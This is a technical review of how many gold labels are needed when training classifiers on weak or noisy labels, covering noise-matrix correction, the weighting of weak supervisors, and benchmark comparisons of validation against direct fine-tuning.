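*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies how to train a classifier when several workers label each example, using gold labels to remove bad workers. In a simplified version, every worker labels every example, and a fifth of the workers are good, meaning they never err. If more than 80% of the workers agree on a label, at least one of them is good, so the label is right. Otherwise, an expert labels the example, and the workers who got it wrong are removed. This removes at least a fifth of the workers and no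 good ones, so the good share rises to at least a quarter. Further expert labels raise it to at least a third, then a half, and finally one, so four gold labels are enough for a dataset of any size.

The actual theorem requires more gold labels, because only a sample of workers labels each example and good workers can err, but the number still does not grow with the dataset. The good workers' error rate must stay below α/16 on every input, which is 1.25% if a fifth of the workers are good.

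These results all assume that some of the weak data is reliable on every kind of example. A single fixed rule can easily violate this assumption, and then the theorems give no guarantee. For example, if a fraud rule flags every purchase by a traveling customer, its correct labels include no legitimate purchases by travelers, so no subset of its labels is a representative sample of correctly labeled purchases.

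### Which errors a student absorbs

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) models each of m weak supervisors as a fixed function equal to the truth plus an error, and the errors can have any pattern. A student trains on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels, with weights that sum to one, and the aim is to find the weights that minimize the student's mean squared error. The student has to be linear in its labels, like a last layer fitted by least squares on top of a frozen network. Training on a mixture of labels then gives the same model as training one student per supervisor and mixing the students with the same weights.

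For a least-squares student, every supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student absorbs the first part and filters out the second:

supervisor's error = absorbed part + filtered part

student's error = A + absorbed part

A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 1. One supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which the student absorbs 4, and another has a squared error of 9, of which the student absorbs 1. The first supervisor is more accurate, but its student has an error of 1 + 4 = 5, while the second supervisor's student has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Choosing the supervisor that is more accurate on the gold set would therefore produce the worse student. Using the gold set to score the trained students avoids this problem.

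Li and Cai prove that even knowing the size of every supervisor's error and exactly how the errors correlate would not determine the student's error. If the student's features have enough dimensions, its error could still lie anywhere in a range as wide as the full error of the mixture. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

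### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

Someone with unlimited unlabeled data can see everything that the supervisors and their students predict. Li and Cai show with a small example that this does not determine the best weights. Every input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors give the labels

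g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The supervisors' labels are the same in both cases, so the students trained on them are also the same, and they predict 2u + z and −2u + z.

If supervisor 1 gets weight t and supervisor 2 gets 1 − t, the student predicts (4t − 2)u + z. Its squared error is 2 + (4t − 2.5)² in the first world and 2 + (4t − 1.5)² in the second.

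| Weight on supervisor 1 | Student's error if the truth is ½u + v | Student's error if the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| 5/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The best weights are (5/8, 3/8) in the first world and (3/8, 5/8) in the second. A method without gold labels sees the same data in both worlds, so it has to choose its weights in the same way. With B = 4t − 2, the regret is (B − ½)² in one world and (B + ½)² in the other, which average to B² + ¼. The expected regret is therefore at least ¼ in at least one of the worlds, even for a method that picks its weights at random.

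Equal weights achieve this minimum. Their error is 2.25, compared with 2 for the best weights, so gold labels would not improve the result much here. Gold labels matter more when choosing a single supervisor, since the wrong one gives an error of 8.25. They also matter when deciding whether to train a student. Supervisor 1's student does worse than supervisor 1 in the first world, with an error of 4.25 compared with 3.25, but better in the second, with 8.25 compared with 11.25. Without gold labels, any method of guessing whether the student will improve on supervisor 1 is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

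If these are the only two possibilities and the gold label has no noise, one gold label is enough, because the two truths have opposite signs on every input. But the difficulty extends beyond this example, because adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the supervisors' labels unchanged. Comparing supervisors' labels can therefore reveal how their errors differ, but not an error they all share.

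### How many gold labels the weights need

Unlabeled data is enough to compute everything in a squared-error comparison of two sets of weights except how the truth correlates with the differences between the students' predictions. Among m students there are at most m − 1 independent differences, so at most m − 1 numbers are missing. Gold labels can estimate each one by averaging, over the gold set, the product of the gold label and the difference between two students' predictions. In the example with two worlds, the students' predictions differ by 4u, and the average product of this difference and the truth is 2 in one world and −2 in the other.

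Li and Cai prove that with n gold labels

expected regret ≤ v²D/n

where v² is a bound on the mean square of the gold labels, and D is the number of unresolved directions, which is at most m − 1. (If there is a good first guess of the truth, v² only has to cover the gap between the labels and the guess.) With v² = 1, keeping the expected regret below 0.05 takes 80 gold labels for five supervisors and 380 for twenty. The number is the same for a student with a hundred features and one with ten thousand. No method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, although the proven upper and lower bounds are a factor of about 170 apart.

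Halving the regret under this bound takes twice as many labels, rather than four times as many as under the Hoeffding bound, because the loss is squared error and small errors in the weights increase it very little. But the number of labels grows with m rather than log m, because the weights can take any value. It grows with log m if the weights can't be negative and the best weighting puts all the weight on one supervisor.

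Additional knowledge can make D smaller. If someone knows the exact rule by which each supervisor learned from the truth, the supervisors' predictions reveal part of the truth, and the gold labels only need to supply the rest. One can also assume that each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the students trained on the others. With at least three supervisors, the unlabeled data then usually determines everything except a single number, so the number of gold labels needed no longer depends on m. But unlabeled data can't confirm either assumption, and language models and hand-written rules have no known training equation, so m − 1 is the safer figure for them.

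### When gold labels alone are better

Mixing supervisors has a limit that more gold labels can't remove. Let R be the extra error that remains even with the best weights. Li and Cai compare the two uses of gold labels in an idealized case, where the features are Gaussian, the gold labels have constant noise variance σ², and the student could represent the truth exactly. With weak supervisors and n gold labels, the error is

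R + (σ² + R)(m − 1)/(n − m)

Any training method that uses only gold labels has an average error of at least σ²d/n over possible truths. Here d is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the true signal is strong enough to learn from n labels.

Suppose there are five supervisors, σ² is 1, R is 0.1 and the effective dimension d is 100. With 200 gold labels, using the supervisors brings the error to 0.12, while training on gold labels alone can't get it below 0.5. With 2,000 gold labels, using the supervisors gives an error of 0.10, while ordinary least squares on the gold labels alone, with 100 features, gives 0.05. Using the supervisors is certainly better up to about 960 labels. If d were 10, training on gold labels alone could be better from about 50 labels on. Weak supervisors are therefore most useful when the task is complex relative to the size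 of the gold set and some mixture of them is already close to the truth.

The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to select a mixture and then train the resulting student further on the same gold labels. That could reduce the error below R.

### Fixed settings and representative gold labels

Li and Cai's proofs use squared error and one linear learner whose settings stay the same for every mixture of labels. Choosing a new stopping time for each mixture or fine-tuning a whole network breaks the linearity. This matters a lot for tuning robust training, because the stopping time affects which errors the student learns, and the theory holds that fixed. The bound on gold labels still applies to averaging the predictions of existing models, whatever settings produced them. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

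These theorems also assume that the gold labels are representative. Charikar and colleagues assume gold points from the distribution of interest, Meister and Valiant assume a random sample of the items, and Li and Cai assume random inputs with unbiased labels. A small random gold set can still miss a rare type of input, and the weights then don't reflect anything particular to that type. If the experts share a bias, more gold labels only give a more precise estimate of the truth plus that bias. None of these guarantees apply when the gold labels cover only the easier part of a task.

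## Experiments with artificial label noise: gold loss correction

Hendrycks and colleagues tested correction on datasets whose labels were already right. They set some examples aside as the gold set and changed the labels of the rest at random, following a corruption matrix of their own choosing. Gold loss correction then works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the weak labels. For any example, it predicts how likely each weak label is.
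2. Run this network on the gold examples, and average its predictions over all gold examples of the same true class. Each average is one row of the estimated corruption matrix.
3. Train a new network to predict the true class. On weakly labeled examples, multiply its predictions by the matrix, which turns them into predictions of the weak label, and compare those with the weak label. On gold examples, leave the matrix out and compare the predictions with the true label directly.

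### Why the averages estimate the matrix

The matrix entry for true class i and weak label j is an average over the examples x of that class:

P(weak j | true i) = average over x in class i of P(weak j | true i, x)

The network from the first step does not know the true class, so it estimates P(weak j | x) instead. The two are the same if the weak label and the true label are independent given the example. Under this assumption,

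entry (i, j) ≈ average, over gold examples in class i, of the network's probability for weak label j

The assumption holds if the weak labeler sees only the example, as a fraud rule does. It also holds if every example has only one possible true class, because knowing the class then adds no information beyond the example. Hendrycks and colleagues generated most of their weak labels from the true ones, so they rely on the second condition, which they say is approximately true of many of their datasets.

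Ambiguous examples can make the labels look worse than they are. Suppose that blurry photographs of a certain kind show a cat half of the time and a dog the other half, and that the weak labels are all correct. The network gives each label a probability of 50%. Averaging these probabilities over the gold cats of this kind then produces a row with 50% errors, even though the weak labels have none.

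Training through the matrix needs a different assumption, that the weak label depends only on the example's true class. If that is true, and the matrix is exact and invertible, then with unlimited data the new network will be as good as one trained on true labels. Estimating the matrix does not require this assumption, so the matrix can be correct even where training through it gives wrong answers.

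### A two-class example

Suppose a fraud rule marks 10% of legitimate payments as fraud, catches 40% of actual frauds, and makes its errors at random within each class.

| True class | Weak label "legitimate" | Weak label "fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A network trained on these labels learns that an obviously fraudulent payment gets the label "fraud" about 40% of the time. Since this is less than half, it classifies every payment as legitimate. Suppose the gold set has three frauds, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.41 and 0.44 of being labeled "fraud". Their average, 0.40, goes into the bottom row of the matrix. The top row comes from the legitimate gold payments in the same way.

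Let s be the new network's probability that a payment is truly fraudulent. The probability that the rule marks it as fraud is then

0.1(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.1 + 0.3s

Among obvious frauds, 40% have the weak label "fraud", so training pushes 0.1 + 0.3s toward 0.4, which moves s toward 1. For obviously legitimate payments, training pushes s toward 0.

*A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2020) solves the same equation after training instead of building it into the loss. It proves that, with unlimited data and classes that don't overlap, a network trained on the weak labels outputs exactly the matrix row of the true class, so inverting the matrix recovers that class. It also shows that, with unlimited data, the uncorrected network is right if the noise replaces fewer than half of the labels with random draws from one fixed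 distribution, because the true class still gets the highest probability. The fraud rule is equivalent to redrawing 70% of the labels, which is why the uncorrected network fails.

The matrix doesn't have to be very accurate to classify clear cases correctly. The new network classifies a payment as fraud when s exceeds one half, which happens when the probability of the weak label "fraud" is above the midpoint between the two rows. If the estimate for frauds were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the midpoint would be 0.35, and obvious frauds at 0.4 would still be above it. Any estimate between 0.1 and 0.7 classifies them correctly. An inaccurate estimate mainly affects payments that are hard to classify anyway.

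### How many gold examples each row needs

A classifier has to learn what every class looks like, while the matrix only records how often each class gets each weak label. The network learns to recognize the patterns from the weakly labeled data, and the gold labels show how the weak labels relate to the true classes. If the weak label depends only on the true class and the network from the first step is perfect, the network makes the same prediction for every example of a class, so one gold example per class determines the whole matrix.

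In practice, predictions vary within a class. If their standard deviation is σ and the class has m gold examples, averaging them gives a matrix entry with a standard error of σ/√m. Counting how often each weak label occurs among the class's gold examples is simpler, and gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m) for an entry with true value p. Averaging is usually more precise, because the standard deviation of predicted probabilities with mean p is at most √(p(1 − p)), and equals that only if every prediction is 0 or 1. The following table is for an entry of 0.4 and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1.

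| Gold examples in the class | Standard error from counting labels | Standard error from averaging predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 7 points |
| 3 | 28 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 3 points |
| 25 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 250 | 3 points | 0.6 points |

If the rule has caught none or all of the gold frauds, counting would produce an estimate outside the tolerable range of 0.1 to 0.7, and the corrected network would classify even obvious frauds as legitimate. This would happen about 28% of the time with three gold frauds and 52% of the time with two. Averaging predictions almost never fails this badly here, even with two examples.

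This applies only to random error. If the first network underestimates the probability of the label "fraud" for all frauds, additional gold labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the total effect of the estimation error by replacing the estimated matrix with the true one. With 100 classes and about 25 gold labels per class, this lowered the classifier's error by only 0.96 percentage points. Adjusting the first network's confidence to match its accuracy made no difference.

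A bigger danger for rare classes is having no gold examples. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a random gold set of 100 payments contains two frauds on average and none 13% of the time. With none, the row for fraud can't be estimated. Experts would find more frauds if they checked more of the payments that the rule flags, but these would be mostly frauds that the rule catches, so a plain average over them would make the rule look better than it is. To correct for this, the bank would have to give more weight to the frauds it found among unflagged payments.

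### Results by trusted fraction

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 small training photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Hendrycks and colleagues added three kinds of noise:

- Uniform noise replaces a label with a random class.
- Flip noise changes the labels of each class to one particular other class.
- Hierarchical noise picks a random class from the same broader category, so "bed" can become "couch" but not "beaver".

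For each kind, they trained networks at 11 noise strengths from 0 to 1 and averaged the test error over them (as the area under the error curve). The table gives this average in percent. "Matrix without gold labels" is an older method by Patrini and colleagues (2016), which estimates each row from an example that the first network is very confident about.

| Dataset and noise | Gold labels per class | Gold data only | No correction | Matrix without gold labels | Gold loss correction |
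|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 250 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| | 1,250 | 17.4 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 250 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| | 1,250 | 17.4 | 52.7 | 37.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 25 | 82.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| | 125 | 52.2 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 25 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| | 125 | 52.2 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | 25 | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
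| | 125 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 47.0 | 25.4 |

The rows correspond to trusted fractions of 5% and 25%, or 2,500 and 12,500 gold labels. (Hendrycks and colleagues define the fraction relative to the weak examples alone, which, taken literally, would make the larger gold set 10,000 labels.) At 10%, the error was between those at 5% and 25%, for example 6.2% on CIFAR-10 with flip noise and 33.9% on CIFAR-100 with uniform noise.

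With flip noise on CIFAR-10, increasing the gold labels from 2,500 to 12,500 lowered the error by only half a point. Correction with 2,500 gold labels also did far better than training on 12,500 gold labels alone. Since 250 labels per class already gave nearly the full benefit, the number needed is probably well below that, but the main CIFAR experiments include no smaller gold set, so they don't show how far below.

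On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, 250 gold labels per class improved on the matrix estimated without gold labels by only a tenth of a point, compared with 32 points for flip noise. The difference has to do with what can be learned from weak labels alone. Suppose a labeler confuses cats and dogs 70% of the time. The resulting labels are identical to those of a labeler who errs 30% of the time but has the two names swapped. No amount of weak data can distinguish the two labelers, but one gold-labeled cat is usually enough. As in list-decodable learning, the gold labels are only needed to choose from a short list of candidates. Half of the noise strengths in the average are above 50% or close to it, so this ambiguity strongly affects the flip results. Gold labels would help much less if only 20% of the weak labels were wrong.

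Two variants of the method show that the improvement comes from the matrix and from how it is estimated. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the gold examples but kept the matrix estimated without gold labels. With 250 gold labels per class and flip noise on CIFAR-10, the error was 47.8%, worse than without training on the gold examples. In the other, they estimated the matrix by counting the first network's most likely labels on the gold examples instead of averaging its probabilities, which raised the error from 9.0% to 22.4% with uniform noise. In the fraud example, the first network's most likely label is "legitimate" for every payment, so both rows would be 1 and 0 and the matrix would be useless.

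CIFAR-100 benefited more from additional gold labels. With uniform noise, going from 25 to 125 per class reduced the error from 42.4% to 27.3%. Part of this may come from a better estimate of the noise matrix, since with 100 classes and half of the labels replaced, each wrong label has a probability of only 0.5%. But the gold examples also serve as training data, and the results with flip noise suggest that this matters more than the better estimate beyond roughly 25 labels per class. With flip noise, the same increase lowered the error by 2.4 points, although knowing the true matrix would have lowered it by only about one point.

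### Near ties and doubtful fractions

On part-of-speech tagging, where a network labels each word in a tweet as a noun, verb and so on, correction improved only modestly on training with gold labels alone when the noise was uniform. At trusted fractions of 5%, 10% and 25%, error was 31.0%, 22.3% and 15.5% with correction, and 35.9%, 23.6% and 16.3% with gold labels alone. With flip noise, however, the error with correction was 15.8% at a trusted fraction of 5%.

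The dataset has only about 1,300 training tweets, so its weak labels could add less than those of a dataset with 50,000 photographs. The pretrained word representations probably also made the task easier to learn from few labels. At full strength, uniform noise makes the weak labels random. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on gold data alone worked better in that case, especially on the tweets, because the corrected network still learns from labels that contain no information.

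Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, look even more impressive. With flip noise and a stated trusted fraction of 5%, correction reduced the error from 50.1% to 3.4%. But 5% of MNIST is about 3,000 images, and the reported error for training on those images alone is 37.6%, whereas a simple network would normally get below 10% with that many. In the published version, Hendrycks and colleagues also label one of the MNIST graphs "1% trusted", a fraction missing from their MNIST results table. The same mismatch occurs for one of the two sets of movie reviews.

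The gold-only errors of 37.6%, 12.9% and 6.6% would fit trusted fractions of 0.1%, 1% and 5% better than the stated 5%, 10% and 25%. If the smaller fractions are correct, about six gold labels per digit were enough for the 3.4% error, which would be strong evidence for very small gold sets. The stated fractions are probably a mistake, but the smaller ones are a guess, so the MNIST results can't support any particular number of gold labels.

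Among the experiments with artificial noise, only those on SVHN, the digit photographs from the tests of semi-supervised learning, have clearly smaller stated fractions. Assuming the standard training set of about 73,000 images, trusted fractions of 0.1%, 1% and 5% are roughly 7, 73 and 370 gold labels per class. With flip noise, correction had errors of 19.4%, 21.7% and 2.2%, compared with 51% for no correction. Seven labels per class therefore removed most of the error, but 73 did slightly worse. Random error in the matrix can't explain this, because it should shrink by a factor of three between 7 and 73 labels. The network trained on gold data alone had an error of about 80% at both smaller fractions, the same as always answering with the most common digit. Training probably went wrong for some reason other than the number of labels.

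### Labels from a weak classifier

In a later experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues generated the weak labels with another network instead of a matrix they had chosen. They trained this network on true labels for only ten passes through the data, then evened out its predicted probabilities so that a class 100 times as likely as another became only 2.5 times as likely. The labels they drew at random from these probabilities were right 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100. Such labels satisfy the independence assumption behind the matrix estimate exactly, because the network labels each example without being given its true label. The true labels used to train the weak network do not count toward the trusted fraction.

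The comparison includes distillation, a method by Li and colleagues (2017) that trains a network on the gold set, uses it to relabel the weak data, and trains a second network on a mix of the new and old labels. All numbers are test errors in percent.

| Dataset | Gold labels per class | Gold data only | No correction | Gold loss correction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 60.4 |
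| | 250 | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| | 500 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 88.3 |
| | 50 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| | 125 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

With 50 gold labels per class on CIFAR-10, correction raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. The uncorrected network was right on about 72% of test images even though 60% of the weak labels it was trained on were wrong, so most of the label errors must have been random enough to average out. This makes the experiment an easy case of learning from a weak supervisor. If the weak network had always given its most likely answer, its errors would have been fewer but more consistent, and a student could have learned those errors more easily.

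Whether correction or distillation works better depends on the number of gold labels. With 250 per class on CIFAR-10, correction is six points better than distillation, which depends on a classifier trained on gold labels. With 500 per class, distillation is better by 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, distillation overtakes correction between 50 and 125 labels per class. That is between 5,000 and 12,500 labels in total, compared with between 2,500 and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, so distillation needs more gold labels in total to overtake correction when there are more classes. Training on gold labels alone is worse than correction throughout the table.

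Hendrycks and colleagues also compared correction with distillation on Clothing1M, a collection of a million product photographs with labels from online shops. They used between 100 and 1,000 gold labels, and correction had the greatest advantage when there were fewest. With all 50,000 available gold labels and a larger network, correction reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the matrix estimated without gold labels. In that experiment they also used a labeled validation set to decide when to stop training, in addition to the gold labels used for correction.

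### A correct matrix does not settle the stopping time

Loss correction may need gold labels to choose when to stop training, even when the noise matrix is perfect. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) trained networks using the true noise matrix to correct the loss, with no other measures against noise. Accuracy on CIFAR rose above that of uncorrected training, peaked early, and then fell back to the uncorrected level as training continued.

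The fraud example shows how this can happen. When the rule has labeled an actual fraud "legitimate", the corrected loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.11, if s is 0, and −ln(0.6), or 0.51, if s is 1. Each of these payments by itself therefore pushes the network toward the wrong answer. The correct answer has the lower loss only on average over many similar frauds, including the 40% labeled "fraud". That average is 0.67 for s = 1 and 0.98 for s = 0. A network that treats similar payments alike learns the right answer, but one that has memorized every payment separately can output s = 0 for each fraud that the rule missed. It then reproduces the weak labels, as if there had been no correction.

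Feng and colleagues conclude that correction fails mainly because networks memorize a finite dataset, and that better estimates of the matrix would not prevent this. The good results in the earlier experiments don't contradict this conclusion, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained fairly small networks for a fixed number of passes and penalized large weights. But their conclusion does mean that a gold set large enough to estimate the matrix may not be large enough for the whole procedure, because anyone using correction also has to choose when to stop training, either with gold labels that the new network has not trained on or with some other signal.

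### When errors depend on the example

The most serious limitation is that a single matrix treats all examples of a class alike. Suppose the fraud rule still marks 10% of legitimate payments as fraud, but travelers now make a tenth of those payments, and the rule marks 40% of theirs and under 7% of everyone else's. The matrix is the same as before, and it would still be estimated correctly from gold labels. But for travelers' legitimate payments, the corrected network fits 0.1 + 0.3s = 0.4, which gives a fraud probability s of 1. Without correction, the network would have classified these payments as legitimate, because 40% is less than half, so the correction causes an error on every one of them even though the matrix is exact.

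In other cases correction does not change the network's answers. Suppose a supervisor labels questions that have two possible answers, each correct equally often. It is always right on the 70% that are easy but right on only 40% of the hard ones, perhaps because those contain a misleading detail. Its overall error rate is 18% for both answers, so the matrix has 0.82 on the diagonal and 0.18 elsewhere. With two classes and equal error rates below one half, correction changes the network's confidence but not which answer it rates more likely. The student therefore learns the supervisor's wrong answers on hard questions with or without correction.

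Separate matrices for easy and hard questions would solve this, because the matrix for hard questions would show that the supervisor is wrong more often than right. Seeing this reliably by counting takes about 65 gold labels on hard questions, which is enough for the supervisor to score below 50% on them in about 95% of gold sets. If experts label randomly chosen questions, they need about 220 gold labels in total. More groups need proportionally more labels, and somebody has to know which examples belong to which group.

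In the extreme case, each example has its own matrix, which is how researchers formally describe such noise. *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels* (2025) notes that no single matrix then applies to all samples. Feng and colleagues add that estimating a matrix that varies by example is generally an ill-posed problem without strong assumptions. To simulate this noise, researchers usually compute separate error probabilities for each example from its features, as *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) explains.

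*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a substantial gap between the results of matrix methods under uniform noise and under noise that depends on the image. But *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) defends using a single matrix on the grounds that it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between examples. Both can be right, because a matrix that is wrong in detail can still improve on no correction, as with the weak classifier. How well a single matrix works depends on whether the errors within some group of examples are consistent enough to outweigh the correct labels there.

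Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that their method can handle some noise of this kind because it trains on the gold examples without the matrix. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, asked why that should follow. Gold examples of travelers' payments would show the network that these can be legitimate, but they would have to outweigh all the weakly labeled payments that suggest otherwise. With 1,000 random gold labels, 98% of them legitimate, about 98 would be for travelers' legitimate payments. If the bank has a million payments in total, it might have 98,000 such payments with weak labels. In the published version, Hendrycks and colleagues add that most of the method's gains appear to come from the matrix.

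A more flexible approach is to replace the matrix with a small network that takes the weak label and the example's features. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* does this and argues that matrix methods work poorly when the noise depends on the example. Its standard gold set has 5,000 images, or 500 per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, equivalent to a trusted fraction of 10% in the older experiments. A harder test on CIFAR-100 uses 1,000 images, or ten per class. Part of the gold set trains the correcting network, and the rest is used to choose which version of the network to keep and how to combine its successive corrections.

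The experiments with feature-dependent correction therefore used gold sets of the same order of magnitude as those used for a single matrix, but neither paper searched for the smallest set that would still work. In principle, a correction that depends on features should need more labels, because it has more to learn. With ten classes, 128 features and 64 hidden units, a two-layer correcting network has about 9,500 weights, compared with 90 free entries in the matrix. These counts exaggerate the difference in labels needed, since the features already come from a network trained on all the data, and similar examples probably need similar corrections.

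Additional labels help only if they include examples of the kind the weak labeler gets wrong. If experts could verify only the easy questions in the earlier example, they would find no errors. The estimated matrix would have ones on the diagonal and change nothing, and a correcting network would have no mistakes to learn from.

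## Experiments with real weak labels: tuning on gold labels or training on them

In most of the image experiments, the researchers created the label errors by drawing them from a table. Keyword rules and small language models make a different kind of error, with patterns that a student can learn. Zhu and colleagues used weak labels from such rules to compare the two main uses of a gold set, which are to choose settings or to train the student, with the same number of gold labels for each.

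### Eight datasets and five methods

The eight datasets are all in English and come from WRENCH, a benchmark with both weak and expert labels. Most of the weak labels come from hand-written rules, with a majority vote where the rules disagree. For film reviews, one rule labels a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another labels it negative if it contains "than this" or "than the film".

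| Dataset | Task | Classes | Weakly labeled examples | Quality of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news article | 4 | 96,000 | 81% |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 2 | 20,000 | 74% |
| Yelp | Positive or negative business review | 2 | 30,400 | 73% |
| TREC | Kind of answer a question asks for | 6 | 4,965 | 63% |
| SemEval | Relation between two things in a sentence | 9 | 1,749 | 77% |
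| ChemProt | Relation between a chemical and a protein | 10 | 12,861 | 55% |
| CoNLL-03 | Names in news text | 4 | 14,041 | 60% |
| OntoNotes | Names in several kinds of text | 18 | 115,812 | 59% |

Quality means accuracy for the first six datasets and F1 score for the two name-finding tasks. The F1 score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the rules find.

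The student was always RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Zhu and colleagues trained it with five methods:

- Plain fine-tuning treats the weak labels as if they were all correct.
- L2R gives each weakly labeled example its own weight and adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the gold set.
- MLC trains a second model to correct the weak labels, again so that the main model does well on the gold set.
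- BOND trains a model on the weak labels and then trains further on the model's own confident predictions.
- COSINE also trains on the model's own predictions, and adds a penalty that pulls examples with the same predicted label together in the model's internal representation and pushes the others apart.

Since L2R and MLC fit something to the gold labels, only the other three methods test selection in the strict sense.

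### Choosing settings without gold labels

Zhu and colleagues chose the settings with a cleanly labeled validation set, with the same set labeled by the rules, or without a validation set, in which case they drew five combinations at random. L2R and MLC can't run without a validation set. The candidate settings ranged from nine combinations of learning rate and warm-up time for plain fine-tuning to 216 combinations for COSINE, not counting the stopping time.

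They measured each method by its relative gain over the weak labels. If the rules are right 73% of the time and the trained model 80% of the time, the gain is 7/73, or about 10%. A model with no gain is useless in practice, since the rules alone would do as well.

With clean validation labels, all five methods did better than the rules, and L2R and COSINE gained the most. With weak validation labels, every method barely beat the rules. Models chosen with weak labels were also no better than models with random settings, so those labels contained almost no usable information about which setting to pick. The fraud example shows how this can happen.

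The stopping time probably explains much of the difference. Early in training, RoBERTa-base's predictions matched the true labels more often than the weak ones, although it was trained only on weak labels. With more training, its predictions moved toward the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues repeated this with versions of the model pretrained on only one million or ten million words, compared with 100 billion for the original. These versions learned the labeling rules' mistakes sooner and struggled to beat the rules at any point, so even a perfect choice of stopping time would have gained little.

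There may be other ways to do without a gold set. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who knows the share of weak labels that are wrong can derive some of the settings from it. But estimating that share usually takes gold labels too.

### How many gold labels selection needs

In the next experiment they varied the size of the clean validation set from 5 to 50 examples per class, or from 50 to 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, with five runs at each size. A few gold labels were usually enough to beat the rules. Performance kept improving with more labels, but mostly leveled off at around 30 per class or 200 sentences.

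Thirty labels per class is 60 in total on IMDb and Yelp, 120 on AGNews, 180 on TREC and 300 on ChemProt. SemEval's validation set is too small for more than 20 per class. The statistical theory gives no reason for the total to grow in proportion to the number of classes, and Zhu and colleagues sampled per class mainly because people usually collect small datasets that way. The result is therefore safer to treat as a range of 60 to 300 labels than as a rule of 30 per class.

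Two exceptions were IMDb, where every method but L2R kept improving up to the largest validation set, and CoNLL-03, where most methods did about equally well at every size. The general result fits the measurements with language-model configurations, where 64 shared labels kept average regret below one point.

The leveling-off also shows that selection can transfer only a limited amount of information from the gold labels to the model. Picking one of 216 combinations conveys about eight bits, because eight yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among 216. Including 50 possible stopping times raises this to about 13 bits. This limit is the same whether experts label 100 examples or 10,000. Once the gold set is large enough to find the best setting on the list, further labels are useful only as training data.

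### The same gold labels as training data

To compare the two uses of gold labels, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the same gold examples, without any weak labels. They tried standard fine-tuning and three variants that train only a small part of the network: adapters and LoRA, which add small trainable layers, and BitFit, which changes only the bias terms.

Direct training would have an unfair advantage if it needed extra gold labels for tuning. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues used one fixed learning rate per variant on all datasets, trained for 6,000 steps and reported the result at the last step. They picked the settings at random from the ranges in earlier papers. In most cases the training loss converged within 300 steps, and training for longer did no harm. When training stops therefore matters much less with correct labels than with weak ones, and all the gold labels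 could be used for training.

They compared these models with COSINE, one of the two best methods for weak labels, which used the gold examples for validation.

| Task | Gold labels at which direct training was ahead |
|---|---|
| IMDb, Yelp, TREC | 10 per class (20 to 60 in total) |
| AGNews | 20 per class (80 in total), with adapters |
| SemEval, ChemProt | 10 to 20 per class (90 to 200 in total) |
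| CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences, the smallest number tested |
| OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

With fewer than about five gold labels per class, COSINE was better. On AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about one point at 20 labels per class, although adapters had already overtaken COSINE. OntoNotes may have needed many more sentences than CoNLL-03 because it has 18 kinds of names, several of them rare. Still, 400 sentences are only about 0.3% of the number COSINE trained on.

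On most tasks, direct training therefore overtook selection with fewer than about 30 labels per class, the point at which selection levelled off.

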